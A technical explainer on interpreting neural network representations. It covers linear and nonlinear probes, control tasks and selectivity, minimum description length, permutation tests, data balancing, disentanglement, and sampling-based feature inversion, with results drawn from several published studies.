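The problem can occur even with equal numbers of red and green images, as in the table above, which has 500 of each. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) found the same weakness with photographs. They trained linear probes for 148 kinds of object on activations from ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. The probes reached an average accuracy of 81% on a balanced test set.

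For each object, they then collected images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe to tell these false alarms from ordinary images without the object. Although none of its training images contained the object, the second probe detected the object with 74% accuracy. It must have relied on things that often appear with the object, such as the road around a car. The two probes' directions in activation space were also more alike (a cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction) than those for related objects such as a sink and a toilet (0.44).

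In another test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the background of every test image with a random one. The standard probes' accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 55.1%. Probes trained on masks were much less accurate to begin with, but their accuracy dropped only from 63.3% to 59.0%. Some of the drop may come from how the network processes odd images, such as a cut-out horse on a random background. But together with the false-alarm experiment, this test is strong evidence that the standard probes relied heavily on the background.

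### How to balance correlated data

With synthetic images, one can sample each property independently, as Rombach and colleagues did with ColorMNIST, but with photographs one usually has to work with the combinations of properties that exist.

One option is to discard images until the cells are equal. In the table above, this means keeping 50 from each cell, or 200 of the 1,000. Another is to keep all the images and weight them. Each image gets the weight

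w = P(colour) × P(parity) / P(colour, parity),

which is 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56 for the common combinations and 0.25/0.05 = 5 for the rare ones. In the weighted data, colour and parity are independent. The result is about as precise as one from 360 balanced images, because it depends so much on the 100 rare ones.

A third option is to compare within groups. If we take only the odd digits, parity no longer varies and can't help the probe. But 90% of the odd digits are red, so a probe that always answers "red" still gets 90% accuracy. We should therefore average the accuracies for red and green images. The same probe then gets 100% on red and 0% on green, an average of 50%. If z contains the exact digit and the proportion of red images differs between, say, 3s and 7s, each group must contain only one digit.

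These corrections only cover properties that somebody has recorded. It is also impossible to balance every property, since 15 yes-or-no properties already have 32,768 combinations. It makes sense to start with the properties that a network could most easily use, such as background and position. For example, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that many probes for the concept "building" responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene.

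No weighting helps if a combination of concepts is missing from the data. Esser and colleagues found no women with beards in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. When they took the average difference between faces with and without beards and moved other faces in that direction, the apparent gender changed in three of the four examples they show. The only remedy is to add the missing combination by finding such photographs or editing existing ones.

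### How much the data set changes the result

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the effect of the data directly. They took a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice, once with 19,733 images from the ADE20k dataset and once with 10,103 from the Pascal dataset. Both datasets are part of Broden and have labels for objects and their parts.

Researchers fitted a regression that predicts the classifier's answer from human labels. For "hockey arena", the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the labels came from the ADE20k dataset, but plaything and road when they came from Pascal.

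The researchers also labelled 123 neurons with the concept that best matched each neuron's strong activations, once using ADE20k and once using Pascal. According to the main text, 60 neurons got very different labels from the two collections, though the appendix gives the number as 69. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

Finally, they trained linear probes for 32 concepts on each collection and compared the directions the probes learned. The average cosine similarity was below 0.1, so the directions were nearly at right angles. But the probes worked well. On average, a probe scored a random image with the concept above a random image without it 92% of the time for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. The choice of data therefore had little effect on whether a linear probe could find these concepts, but it greatly changed the direction the probe found. This matters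 for any later step that edits the representation along such a direction.

Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend test images that resemble the model's training data. This is good advice for explaining a model's usual behaviour, but such images may share the training data's correlations. Testing whether a layer represents dogs separately from grass requires images of dogs indoors and of grass without dogs, even if these are rare in the training data.

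Piratla and colleagues replied that part of the disagreement is noise, and that a better method can reduce it. They compared the same two collections for 50 scenes, using 730 concepts. They scored each concept by dividing its rank in the list of important concepts by the length of the list. The scores from the two collections differed by 0.41 on average with TCAV, and by 0.19 with their own method. Their method measures how well the model's activations can reproduce CLIP's score for each concept, and gives less weight to concepts that fit poorly.

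A regression on human labels also gave a difference of 0.41, so errors in detecting the concepts can't be the whole explanation. The new method gains some of its stability by assigning almost no importance to concepts that are rare or absent in the test images. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that a model may still use a concept that scores near zero.

Some concepts are hard to detect. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear probes on a standard network's activations and scored them by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts, against 37.5% for the scenes these concepts are supposed to explain. A low score for "screen door" may only mean that screen doors are small, rare or inconsistently labelled. Before concluding that a layer has discarded a concept, one should check that the concept can be predicted from the original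 image or from another network.

### Concepts that nobody listed

If the list contains only digit class and the two colours, the analysis will not test whether z keeps the slant of the digit, and readers may mistake the three results for a complete account.

A missing concept can also distort the results for the listed ones. Piratla and colleagues analyse a case with two irrelevant concepts. Suppose that the model's output is u, which nobody has listed, and that the two listed concepts consist almost entirely of something else, v:

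c₁ = 0.02u + 0.98v and c₂ = 0.01u + 0.99v.

A regression can reproduce the output exactly as 99c₁ − 98c₂, which gives both concepts huge weights even though neither has much to do with the output. One method avoids this by shrinking the weights of uncertain concepts.

A longer list, however, can lower the ranking of relevant concepts. When Piratla and colleagues added up to 50 irrelevant animals to a list of 12 concepts for a classifier of cars and planes, two other methods based on CLIP ranked the original concepts progressively lower. People also struggle with long lists. In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues with 125 participants, those who checked an image for 8 concepts recognised 72% of the ones present, while those who checked for 32 recognised 57%.

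Esser and colleagues offer a partial solution. They convert z into a group of coordinates for each listed concept and another group, the residual factor, for everything else in z. The conversion is reversible, so it preserves any unlisted property in z, and training pushes that property into the residual. In one experiment with animal faces, the only listed concept was the kind of animal. They generated a new image from the animal factor of one image and the residual of another. It showed the kind of animal in the first image looking the same way as the animal in the second. The residual therefore contained gaze direction, an unlisted property that people could recognise by looking at the images.

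The residual doesn't help with unlisted concepts that z has lost. If z is invariant to slant, none of the factors contain slant. It belongs to the left-out variation v, which requires a different method. ACE has the same limitation because it groups segments by their activations. If a layer discards colour, red and green strokes of the same shape have the same activations, so ACE puts them in the same group. No group then represents colour, and someone would have to notice the mixed colours within a group to realise that the layer has discarded it.

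### Why discovery needs some supervision

A program that could split a representation into its natural concepts without examples would be convenient. One common approach, called disentanglement, is to look for coordinates that vary independently. Esser and colleagues' method has an unsupervised version that converts z into independent coordinates, each following a standard bell curve.

Suppose that z contains the slant s and the stroke thickness t of a digit, that these are independent, and that both have a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The method could output s and t. It could equally well output

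p = (s + t)/√2 and q = (s − t)/√2.

The variables p and q are also independent, with the same bell curves. Converting (s, t) to (p, q) is a reflection, which preserves vector lengths and volumes. The training objective depends only on these two quantities, so both solutions score exactly the same. But p mixes slant with thickness, and no one would have a name for it.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved a general version of this. Whenever data come from two or more independent factors, infinitely many other sets of independent factors produce the same data, with every new factor mixing all the old ones. Unlabelled data therefore can't determine which set matches human concepts. A method may still find human concepts because of assumptions built into the model, but success on one data set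 doesn't guarantee success on another.

A small amount of supervision can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose we have pairs of digits with nearly the same thickness but unrelated slants, so that the correlation within pairs is 0.9 for t, 0 for s, and 0.45 for each of p and q. Esser and colleagues' training on pairs requires the paired images to agree in one coordinate and be unrelated in the other. The coordinates (s, t) meet this requirement, but (p, q) don't. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) showed that, in theory, knowing how many factors differ between two images can be enough, without knowing which ones.

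Pairs can separate concepts only if those concepts vary separately across the pairs. If thick digits in the pairs were always red, thickness and colour would remain mixed. The residual factor has no pairs of its own, so if it contains both slant and position, each of its coordinates can be any mixture of the two.

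## Reading concepts out of a representation with probes

Once the concepts vary independently in the test images, we can train a probe to predict each one from z. If the probe does much better than chance on new images, z contains usable information about the concept. But high accuracy doesn't show that training the network put the information there, or how much of the computation the probe did itself. Most of the effort in probing goes into controls that address these two questions.

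### The procedure

1. Freeze the network's weights, so that training the probe can't change z.
2. Run every image through the network and save the activations at each layer of interest.
3. Split the images into a set for training the probe, a set for choosing its settings and a set for the final test.
4. Train a linear probe on the saved activations.
5. Measure its accuracy on the final test set and compare it with chance.
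6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with a nonlinear probe.

A linear probe for a concept with several classes computes

p = softmax(Az + b).

The matrix A has one row of weights per class, and b is a list of constants. Az + b gives one score per class, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual nonlinear probe has one hidden layer, p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁z)), where g is ReLU.

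Chance accuracy is 10% for ten equally common digits. If a background colour is a random mixture of red, green and blue, the probe can predict the amount of each. It is then scored by R² instead of accuracy, and chance is 0.

Near-copies of an image must all go into the same set. Suppose the data contain one handwritten 3 in several colours. If some copies are in the training set and others in the final test set, the probe can get the digit right by recognising the handwriting.

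A probe's accuracy on its training images means very little. The object probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues each classified all 100 of their training images correctly, because the layer had far more than 100 activations, but they averaged only 81% on new images. Many different weight vectors can achieve such a perfect fit, and which one the probe learns depends partly on the optimisation algorithm.

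A probe's accuracy can depend on which layer is probed. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, trained ResNet-18 classifiers on a tenth of ImageNet and probed them for two concepts. Accuracy for "snake" rose with depth, probably because the classifiers were trained to recognize 17 kinds of snake. The other concept was a transition from fine detail to a smooth area, such as pomegranate seeds on a plain background. Accuracy for this concept peaked in the middle layers and was comparatively low in the earliest and latest ones. Someone who probed only the last layer could have concluded that the network doesn't detect such transitions.

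The final test set for the transitions contained only 20 images, half of which contained the concept. For a probe at chance accuracy, the standard error on 20 images is √(0.25/20), or about 11 percentage points. With 1,000 images it is 1.6 points.

### From single units to directions

As Konz and colleagues recount, Alain and Bengio trained linear probes in 2016 to predict the class of an ImageNet image from each layer of a classifier, and found that accuracy rose steadily with depth. In 2017, Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, a method for finding human concepts in single filters. It compares the places in an image where a filter is most active with a mask of the concept. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

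Two methods from 2018 replaced the single filter with a weighted combination. Net2Vec learns one weight per filter, so that the whole layer predicts the mask. Kim and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict only whether an image contains the concept. Each classifier's weights form a concept activation vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary between images with and without the concept.

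Vectors also let researchers compare concepts. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, trained probes for body parts on three image networks. The vectors for hand and arm were similar, as were those for leg and foot, while the vector for eye differed most from the rest. Schwalbe also found no sign that the networks represent the same body part differently for near and distant people.

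### The untrained baseline

For the untrained baseline, researchers repeat the whole procedure on the same architecture with random weights. Comparing the results separates what training added from what the pixels and the architecture already provide. Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, which trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name an object's shape, texture or colour, show why this comparison matters.

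Hermann and Lampinen's main data set contained 100 versions of each combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, for a total of 100,000 images. They trained each classifier to distinguish seven values of a target property, using 3,430 images in which the three properties were uncorrelated. They then trained linear probes on the last convolutional layer and two later layers of AlexNet, and on the activations of ResNet-50 before and after its final pooling step. For each probe they tried 36 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Chance accuracy was one in seven, or 14.3%.

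Probes decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet and from an untrained ResNet-50. Accuracy was next highest for shape, then texture. Each image in a second data set showed a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. In the last convolutional layer of the untrained AlexNet, probes identified both the large letter and the small one with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% by chance. Accuracy was about 25% in the untrained ResNet-50.

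In the untrained AlexNet, accuracy fell from each of these layers to the next for every property. A decline across layers in a trained network therefore does not by itself show that training removed anything. Showing that requires comparing the trained and untrained networks at the same layer.

In both architectures, training enhanced the target property and partly suppressed the other two. In AlexNet, the suppressed properties were easiest to read from the last convolutional layer and became harder to read towards the output. For example, a network trained to name shapes loses some of its readable information about colour, but a linear probe can still recover some of that information close to the output.

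Suppose that a probe classifies eight background colours with 100% accuracy on the untrained SqueezeNet and 60% on the trained one, where chance is 12.5%. Training has partly suppressed colour, but without the untrained result, the 60% could be mistaken for evidence that the network has learned to represent it. Discarding a concept is usually a matter of degree, so a report should give both accuracies and the chance level.

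A network can suppress a property even when that property often goes with its target. Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the two matched, for example an object's colour and its shape, from 10% of images (no correlation) to 90%. The network suppressed the non-target property by about the same amount at almost every level, and slightly enhanced it only at 90%.

They also trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. The first half of each list determined an easy property, which a single linear layer can compute, and the second half determined a hard one, an XOR of two inputs. The network relied more on the easy property even when it matched the correct answer only 80% of the time and the hard one matched 90% of the time. Probing the network before training partly predicted this preference, since a probe could read the easy property with about 75% accuracy but could not read the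 hard one at all.

Probes could read the hard property reliably only when the network was using it. Nonlinear probes with 64 hidden units and 2,048 training examples did little better than linear ones. Probes could still read the values of single inputs with about 80% accuracy, even when the property those inputs belonged to was useless for the task. These findings are compatible because a partial loss of information about the inputs can cause a much larger loss of information about the property. If a probe reads each of two inputs correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the XOR computed from its readings is correct only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

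### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorising. Suppose we want to know whether a language model encodes parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word from z can simply learn a list of words and their parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe can memorise labels. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags in their data at random, so "dog" might count as a verb wherever it occurs. These random assignments didn't exist when the model was trained, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

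They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. For its first layer, the results were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real tags but far better at memorising, so its small advantage is no reason to think that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units made the nonlinear probes for this task more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not.

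Nonlinear probes had a clearer advantage on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% accuracy, against 89.0% for the simplest probe, but its selectivity was −0.7, against 6.6 for the simplest probe. Hewitt and Liang still concluded that the simpler probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure, because nonlinear probes remained the most accurate even with settings chosen for selectivity.

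Selectivity can also change how one compares layers. With a linear probe, accuracy on the real tags was 97.2% for ELMo's first layer, 96.6% for its second, and 96.3% for a version that kept ELMo's word embeddings (its fixed vector for each word) but processed them with random weights. The second layer was only 0.3 points more accurate than this partly untrained version, but its selectivity was 31.4, against 20.6. This suggests that the probe on the second layer depended less on recognising individual words.

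However, the accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as the probe. For the coloured digits, with eight background colours, a control task could assign a random label, A or B, to each of the 80 combinations of digit and background. If z contains both properties, a large enough probe can memorise all 80 labels and score 100%. If z contains only the digit, the probe can do no better than choosing the more common label for each digit, which gives about 64% on average. The same probe is therefore more selective on the layer without colour.

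*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this with three probing methods. Accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when the language model had random weights, so the probe alone can't explain that accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags are also too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal probe for the task just memorises each word's tag. These are good reasons to use selectivity mainly for comparing probes on the same layer. Low selectivity is also not evidence that the concept is absent. It means we can't tell whether the probe has exploited spurious features, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

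A simpler control shuffles the labels among the examples. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used it on small sequence models. On the paper's hardest task, S₃, the control probes scored between 17.5% and 17.9%, close to the baseline of 17.7%, while the real probes scored at least 93.8%. Shuffled labels have no pattern that carries over to new examples, so a control accuracy above the baseline would point to a mistake, such as overlap between the training and test sets. Unlike random tags for whole words, this control doesn't measure how much a probe memorises recurring items.

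Researchers can also design the shuffle to test for a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) separate internal states of a language model that lead to success from those that don't. Success is more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between the states and their labels.

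Each probe's score was the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure. The real probes scored higher than their controls by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were picking up more than the position.

### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort in bits, as a description length. If a sender has the activations and the labels, and a receiver has only the activations, the description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels.

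One way to do this is the online code. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any model, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both sides then train the same probe on these labels. The sender uses its predictions to encode the next block, which costs −log₂ p bits for a label to which the probe gave probability p. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1 | activations).

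Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose we have 1,000 images with two equally common colours and send the labels in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 100 bits. On layer A, the probe learns the colour almost at once and needs 0.1 bits per label for the second block and 0.05 for the third, so the total is 100 + 40 + 25 = 165 bits. On layer B, the probe still needs 0.9 bits per label for the second block but only 0.05 for the third, so the total is 100 + 360 + 25 = 485 bits. The probes are equally good on the last block, but the colour is much easier to learn from layer A.

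The variational code instead transmits the probe itself:

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | zᵢ)].

The first term is the description length of the probe's weights θ, where α is the distribution both sides assumed before training and β is the distribution after training. The second term is the description length of the labels yᵢ, given the activations zᵢ and the probe. Many precise weights take a long description, so training removes neurons that increase the first term more than they reduce the second.

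Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's word embeddings, its accuracy was 93.7% for the real tags and 96.3% for the random ones, so the embeddings would seem to encode the random tags better if judged by accuracy alone. The description length under the variational code was 163,000 bits for the real tags and 267,000 for the random ones, and the online code gave similar lengths. Across ten sizes and shapes of probe, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight cases and description length in none. After training removed the unneeded units, the probes for the real tags had 33 to 75 units in each of the last two layers, while those for the random tags had 137 to 481.

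Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. A part-of-speech probe on ELMo's first layer was 97.8% accurate with trained weights and 95.7% accurate when the layers above the embeddings had random weights. The online code was 192,000 bits long for the trained model and 294,000 for the random one. The online and variational codes occasionally rank the models differently. On deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for the second layer was slightly shorter for the random model, while the online code was shorter for the trained one.

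The online code seems the better choice for most purposes because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times on growing amounts of data. It also fits the idea of usable information, since it measures how easily a given class of probes can learn the concept.

### Significance tests

With enough neurons and concepts, some will match by chance. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) searched TabPFN, a network for data in tables, for neurons that respond to medical diagnoses. The search covered 24 layers of 192 neurons each and 660 diagnoses or groups of diagnoses, which makes about three million pairs. If no pair had a real connection, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce around 150,000 false discoveries.

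ConceptTracer calculates two scores for each pair. Saliency is the mutual information between the neuron's activation and the diagnosis, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Selectivity, which Hewitt and Liang define differently, is the neuron's saliency for one concept divided by the sum of its saliencies for all the concepts listed, so it tends to be higher when the list is shorter.

To find out which scores could arise by chance, Knauer and colleagues used a permutation test:

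1. Shuffle the patients' diagnoses, moving all the diagnoses of one patient together, so that the diagnoses keep their relations to each other but lose their relation to the activations.
2. Calculate the scores again and record the largest one.
3. Repeat this many times, and accept a real score only if it exceeds nearly all of the recorded maximums.

Comparing each score with the maximums corrects for the number of pairs. Less than 1% of the neurons passed for both saliency and selectivity. This result covers only single neurons, so the rest may still encode diagnoses jointly.

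The same test works for probes if one retrains the probe on each set of shuffled labels. It rules out luck but not confounds. If patients with heart failure are also older, a neuron that responds only to age can pass the test for heart failure, because shuffling the heart failure labels also breaks their connection to age.

*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a representation has any preferred directions. This matters for methods that search for concepts without labels, because they return a set of directions even for pure noise. The test rotates each image's vector randomly and independently of the others, keeping its length. If the original vectors had no preferred directions, the rotated ones should be statistically the same.

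Zhao and colleagues compared the original vectors with the rotated ones on two measures: how far the distribution along the main directions of variation departs from a bell curve, and how sparse the coordinates can become under the best rotation. For ImageNet photographs, both measures were far outside the range for the rotated vectors. For images of random noise, the p-values were 0.62 and 0.81, so there was no evidence of structure. A positive result justifies looking for concept directions in the vectors, but it isn't evidence that any particular direction represents "dog" or "red".

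### Accurate probes that find the wrong feature

None of these controls rules out that the probe has learned a property that merely accompanies the concept. The false-alarm probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, trained only on images without the object, indicate how large this problem can be. Their average cosine similarity with the standard probes was 0.62, so about 38% (0.62²) of a typical standard probe's squared length lies along the false-alarm direction.

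In one example, the researchers generated images that strongly excited the standard probe for "car", and these contained vegetation and pieces of road. They then removed the shared part,

v_new = v − (v · v_false) v_false,

where v and v_false are the two directions, each scaled to length 1. Images for the new direction showed far less road and vegetation. Some caution is necessary here, because a false alarm for a car may well be a lorry. Removing its direction could also remove wheels and windscreens, which do belong to the concept.

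Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues proposed three measures of whether a probe's direction matches the intended concept, which they call alignment. Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy on the test images with random backgrounds described earlier. The segmentation score is the share of the probe's positive evidence that comes from inside the object's mask. This share can be calculated exactly because a linear probe adds up contributions from every position in the image. The table gives averages for several kinds of probe.

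| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Linear classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Difference between averages | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Trained on masks | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Trained on masks, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Mean of classifier and mask probes, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

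A pooled probe has one weight per filter instead of one for every position. Pooling improved nearly every figure and made probes much less likely to respond to the upper corners of the image. Some of that response remained, perhaps because the padding that the network adds around the edges of its input lets the filters themselves encode position. The third probe's direction is the average activation with the object minus the average without it. This probe worked well with few images but didn't improve with more, because a rare counterexample barely changes an average.

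The best hard accuracy was only about 61%, where chance is 50%. The segmentation scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. A probe whose evidence was spread evenly over the image would score exactly the object's share of the image area, so that share should also be reported.

The third measure, augmentation robustness, starts with a change that leaves the object in place, such as flipping the image or replacing the background. If the change moves the activations by Δz, the robustness is

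R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖.

R is 1 if the change never moves the activations along the probe's direction. For new backgrounds, the standard probe scored 0.938 and the probe trained on masks scored 0.990. A randomly chosen direction is almost perpendicular to any given change, so in a space of 10,000 dimensions it would score about 0.992 on average. The standard probe is therefore more sensitive to the background than a random direction would be, and a high R is informative only if the probe also detects the concept.

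### What a failed probe shows

A failed probe shows that one type of probe, trained on a certain amount of data, couldn't extract the concept from one layer. A different type may succeed, as the small nonlinear probe did in the XOR example. More training data may also help, and Voita and Titov's learning curves show how much this matters when the concept is hard to extract. The concept may also be readable in another layer, as the transitions from fine detail to smooth areas were.

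A probe can also score poorly because of how it was trained. Net2Vec's average IoU for parts of objects was below 0.05, and Schwalbe notes that marking every pixel as part of the object gives the same score. Schwalbe used the same kind of linear probe on AlexNet and VGG16, but changed the loss function and optimiser, reduced the batch size from 64 to 8 and raised the learning rate tenfold. The scores for body parts improved considerably, which showed that the networks had represented the parts and that the poor results had come from the training settings.

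A probe's failure to find a concept is more informative if the same probe finds it in an earlier layer or in the untrained network, since this shows that the labels and the training procedure work. It is also more informative if a nonlinear probe fails too and if accuracy stays flat as the training set grows. The result should then include the highest accuracy that the test can't rule out. If a probe for two colours gets 50% of 1,000 test images right, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 53%, so the representation may still contain a little colour information that this probe can use.

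No set of probes can test every possible way of reading a concept from a representation. Generating different images with the same representation z avoids this problem. If those images vary in colour, no method can recover the colour from z alone.

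## Generating inputs to see what a representation leaves out

One can find out what a layer discards by generating many images with the same representation z and comparing them. Properties that stay constant across the images are probably in z, and properties that vary are not. If z comes from a red 3 and the generated images are 3s of every colour, the layer has kept the digit and discarded the colour. This method doesn't require labels and can reveal a property that nobody thought to list as a concept.

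### Why one reconstruction is not enough

Feature inversion means recovering an input from its activations z. The early methods produced one image for each z. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) adjusted the pixels of an image by gradient descent until its activations matched z. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) trained a second network to turn z directly into an image.

Neither method shows what z leaves out. Take the two-pixel layer z = a + b again, with z = 10. The pairs (3, 7), (7, 3) and (10, 0) all produce this value. A network trained to reconstruct the pixels from z by minimising squared error will output the average of all the pairs that do, which is (5, 5) if the two pixels have the same distribution. Someone who saw only this output might conclude that the pixels were equally bright.

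Gradient descent has a different problem, which is that its result depends on where the search starts. The error (a + b − 10)² changes at the same rate with a as with b, so each step changes both pixels by the same amount. A search that starts at (2, 0) ends at (6, 4), and the difference of 2 comes entirely from the starting point.

Dosovitskiy and Brox's network is less likely to output a blurred average, because its training also rewarded images that look real. But if z contained no information about colour, the network would still have to give the digit some colour, and a viewer couldn't tell whether that colour came from z.

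Rombach and colleagues therefore treat inversion as a problem with many answers and sample from those answers. Nash, Kushman and Williams did this in 2019, but Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) write in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* that the type of generator Nash and colleagues used doesn't work well for high-resolution images.

### Sampling with an invertible network

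Rombach and colleagues' method has five steps:

1. Train an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from the code.
2. Train an invertible neural network t that converts the code into the left-out variation v, given z.
3. To generate an image for a particular z, draw a random v from a standard bell curve.
4. Run t backwards with this v and z to get a code.
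5. Decode the code into an image, and repeat with a new v.

The autoencoder has an encoder E and a decoder D. The code z̄ = E(x) has 64 numbers for the coloured digits and 128 for photographs of faces and animals. It has to contain nearly everything visible in the image, including whatever z discards. The autoencoder doesn't depend on the network under study, so the same one can be used for every layer, and differences between layers can't come from differences between decoders.

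The network t is a stack of blocks. Each block splits its input into two halves, u₁ and u₂, and computes

u₁′ = u₁ × s₁(u₂, h) + m₁(u₂, h)

u₂′ = u₂ × s₂(u₁′, h) + m₂(u₁′, h).

Here h is a resized version of z, and s₁, s₂, m₁ and m₂ are ordinary small networks. To run a block backwards, one first calculates u₂ = (u₂′ − m₂(u₁′, h)) / s₂(u₁′, h) and then recovers u₁ in the same way. The small networks never run backwards, so they can be as complicated as necessary.

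Training adjusts t to maximise the likelihood of the real codes given the real representations. The change-of-variables rule gives the probability density of a code as

p(z̄ | z) = N(v) × |det ∇t(z̄ | z)|, where v = t(z̄ | z).

N is the standard bell curve, and the determinant measures how much t stretches or shrinks volumes near z̄. Taking the negative logarithm gives the loss for one image:

ℓ = ½‖t(z̄ | z)‖² − log |det ∇t(z̄ | z)| + constant.

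The first term pulls v towards zero. The second prevents t from shrinking every code to zero, because shrinking makes the determinant small and the loss large.

A case with a single number shows why this works. Suppose the code is just the brightness of the background, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the data set, and let

v = (z̄ − m(z)) / s(z).

The loss is then (z̄ − m(z))² / (2s(z)²) + log s(z), plus a constant. Its average is lowest when m(z) and s(z) are the mean and standard deviation of brightness among images with that z. Inverting t gives z̄ = m(z) + s(z)v. If z contains nothing about brightness, m is 0 and s is 1, so the samples cover the whole range. If z determines brightness to within about 0.1, the samples differ by only about 0.1. In both cases v follows the same bell curve whatever z is, so v is independent of z.

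If z fixed the brightness exactly, s would shrink towards zero and the loss would fall without limit. Rombach and colleagues avoid this by making the encoder add a little random noise to the code.

The real v has 128 numbers, as many as the code, because t is invertible. If z determines nearly everything in the image, changing those numbers hardly affects the image.

### What the samples revealed

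Rombach and colleagues generated images from SqueezeNet's representations of the coloured digits at two points in training. After 4,000 steps, samples with the same z showed different digits, but their background colour depended on z. After 36,000 steps, samples with the same z showed the same digit, and their background colour no longer depended on z. This is direct evidence that the trained layer keeps the digit and discards most of the background colour, though a grid of images can't show the exact amounts.

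They also compared their samples from AlexNet with reconstructions by Dosovitskiy and Brox's method, using photographs of animals. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| AlexNet layer | Rombach and colleagues | Dosovitskiy and Brox |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 23.6 | 25.2 |
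| First fully connected layer | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| Second fully connected layer | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| Class scores | 26.4 | 36.1 |
| Output (class probabilities) | 27.4 | 352.6 |

The two methods are close in the earlier layers, where z still determines most of the image. At the output, a great many different images fit the same probabilities, and a method that has to return a single image fails. But FID only measures how realistic the images are. A generator that ignored z and produced a random animal each time could also score well, so these figures don't show that the samples match z.

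For the face-recognition network FaceNet, Rombach and colleagues generated 250 samples for each of 100 photographs, at several depths. The variance of the pixels grew roughly exponentially with depth, which suggests that most of the discarding happens in FaceNet's deepest layers. Samples from deeper layers varied more in pose, which is desirable in a network that should recognise a person from any angle. The glasses mentioned earlier, however, remained visible even in the average of the samples, which blurs anything that varies freely.

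Pixel variance is a crude measure of what a layer leaves out. A new background changes far more pixels than a new pair of glasses, so a layer could discard information about glasses while barely changing the variance. The images are more informative here.

FaceNet also preserves properties that its training didn't require. When Rombach and colleagues ran it on animal faces without retraining it, even the samples generated from its last layer somewhat resembled the original animal.

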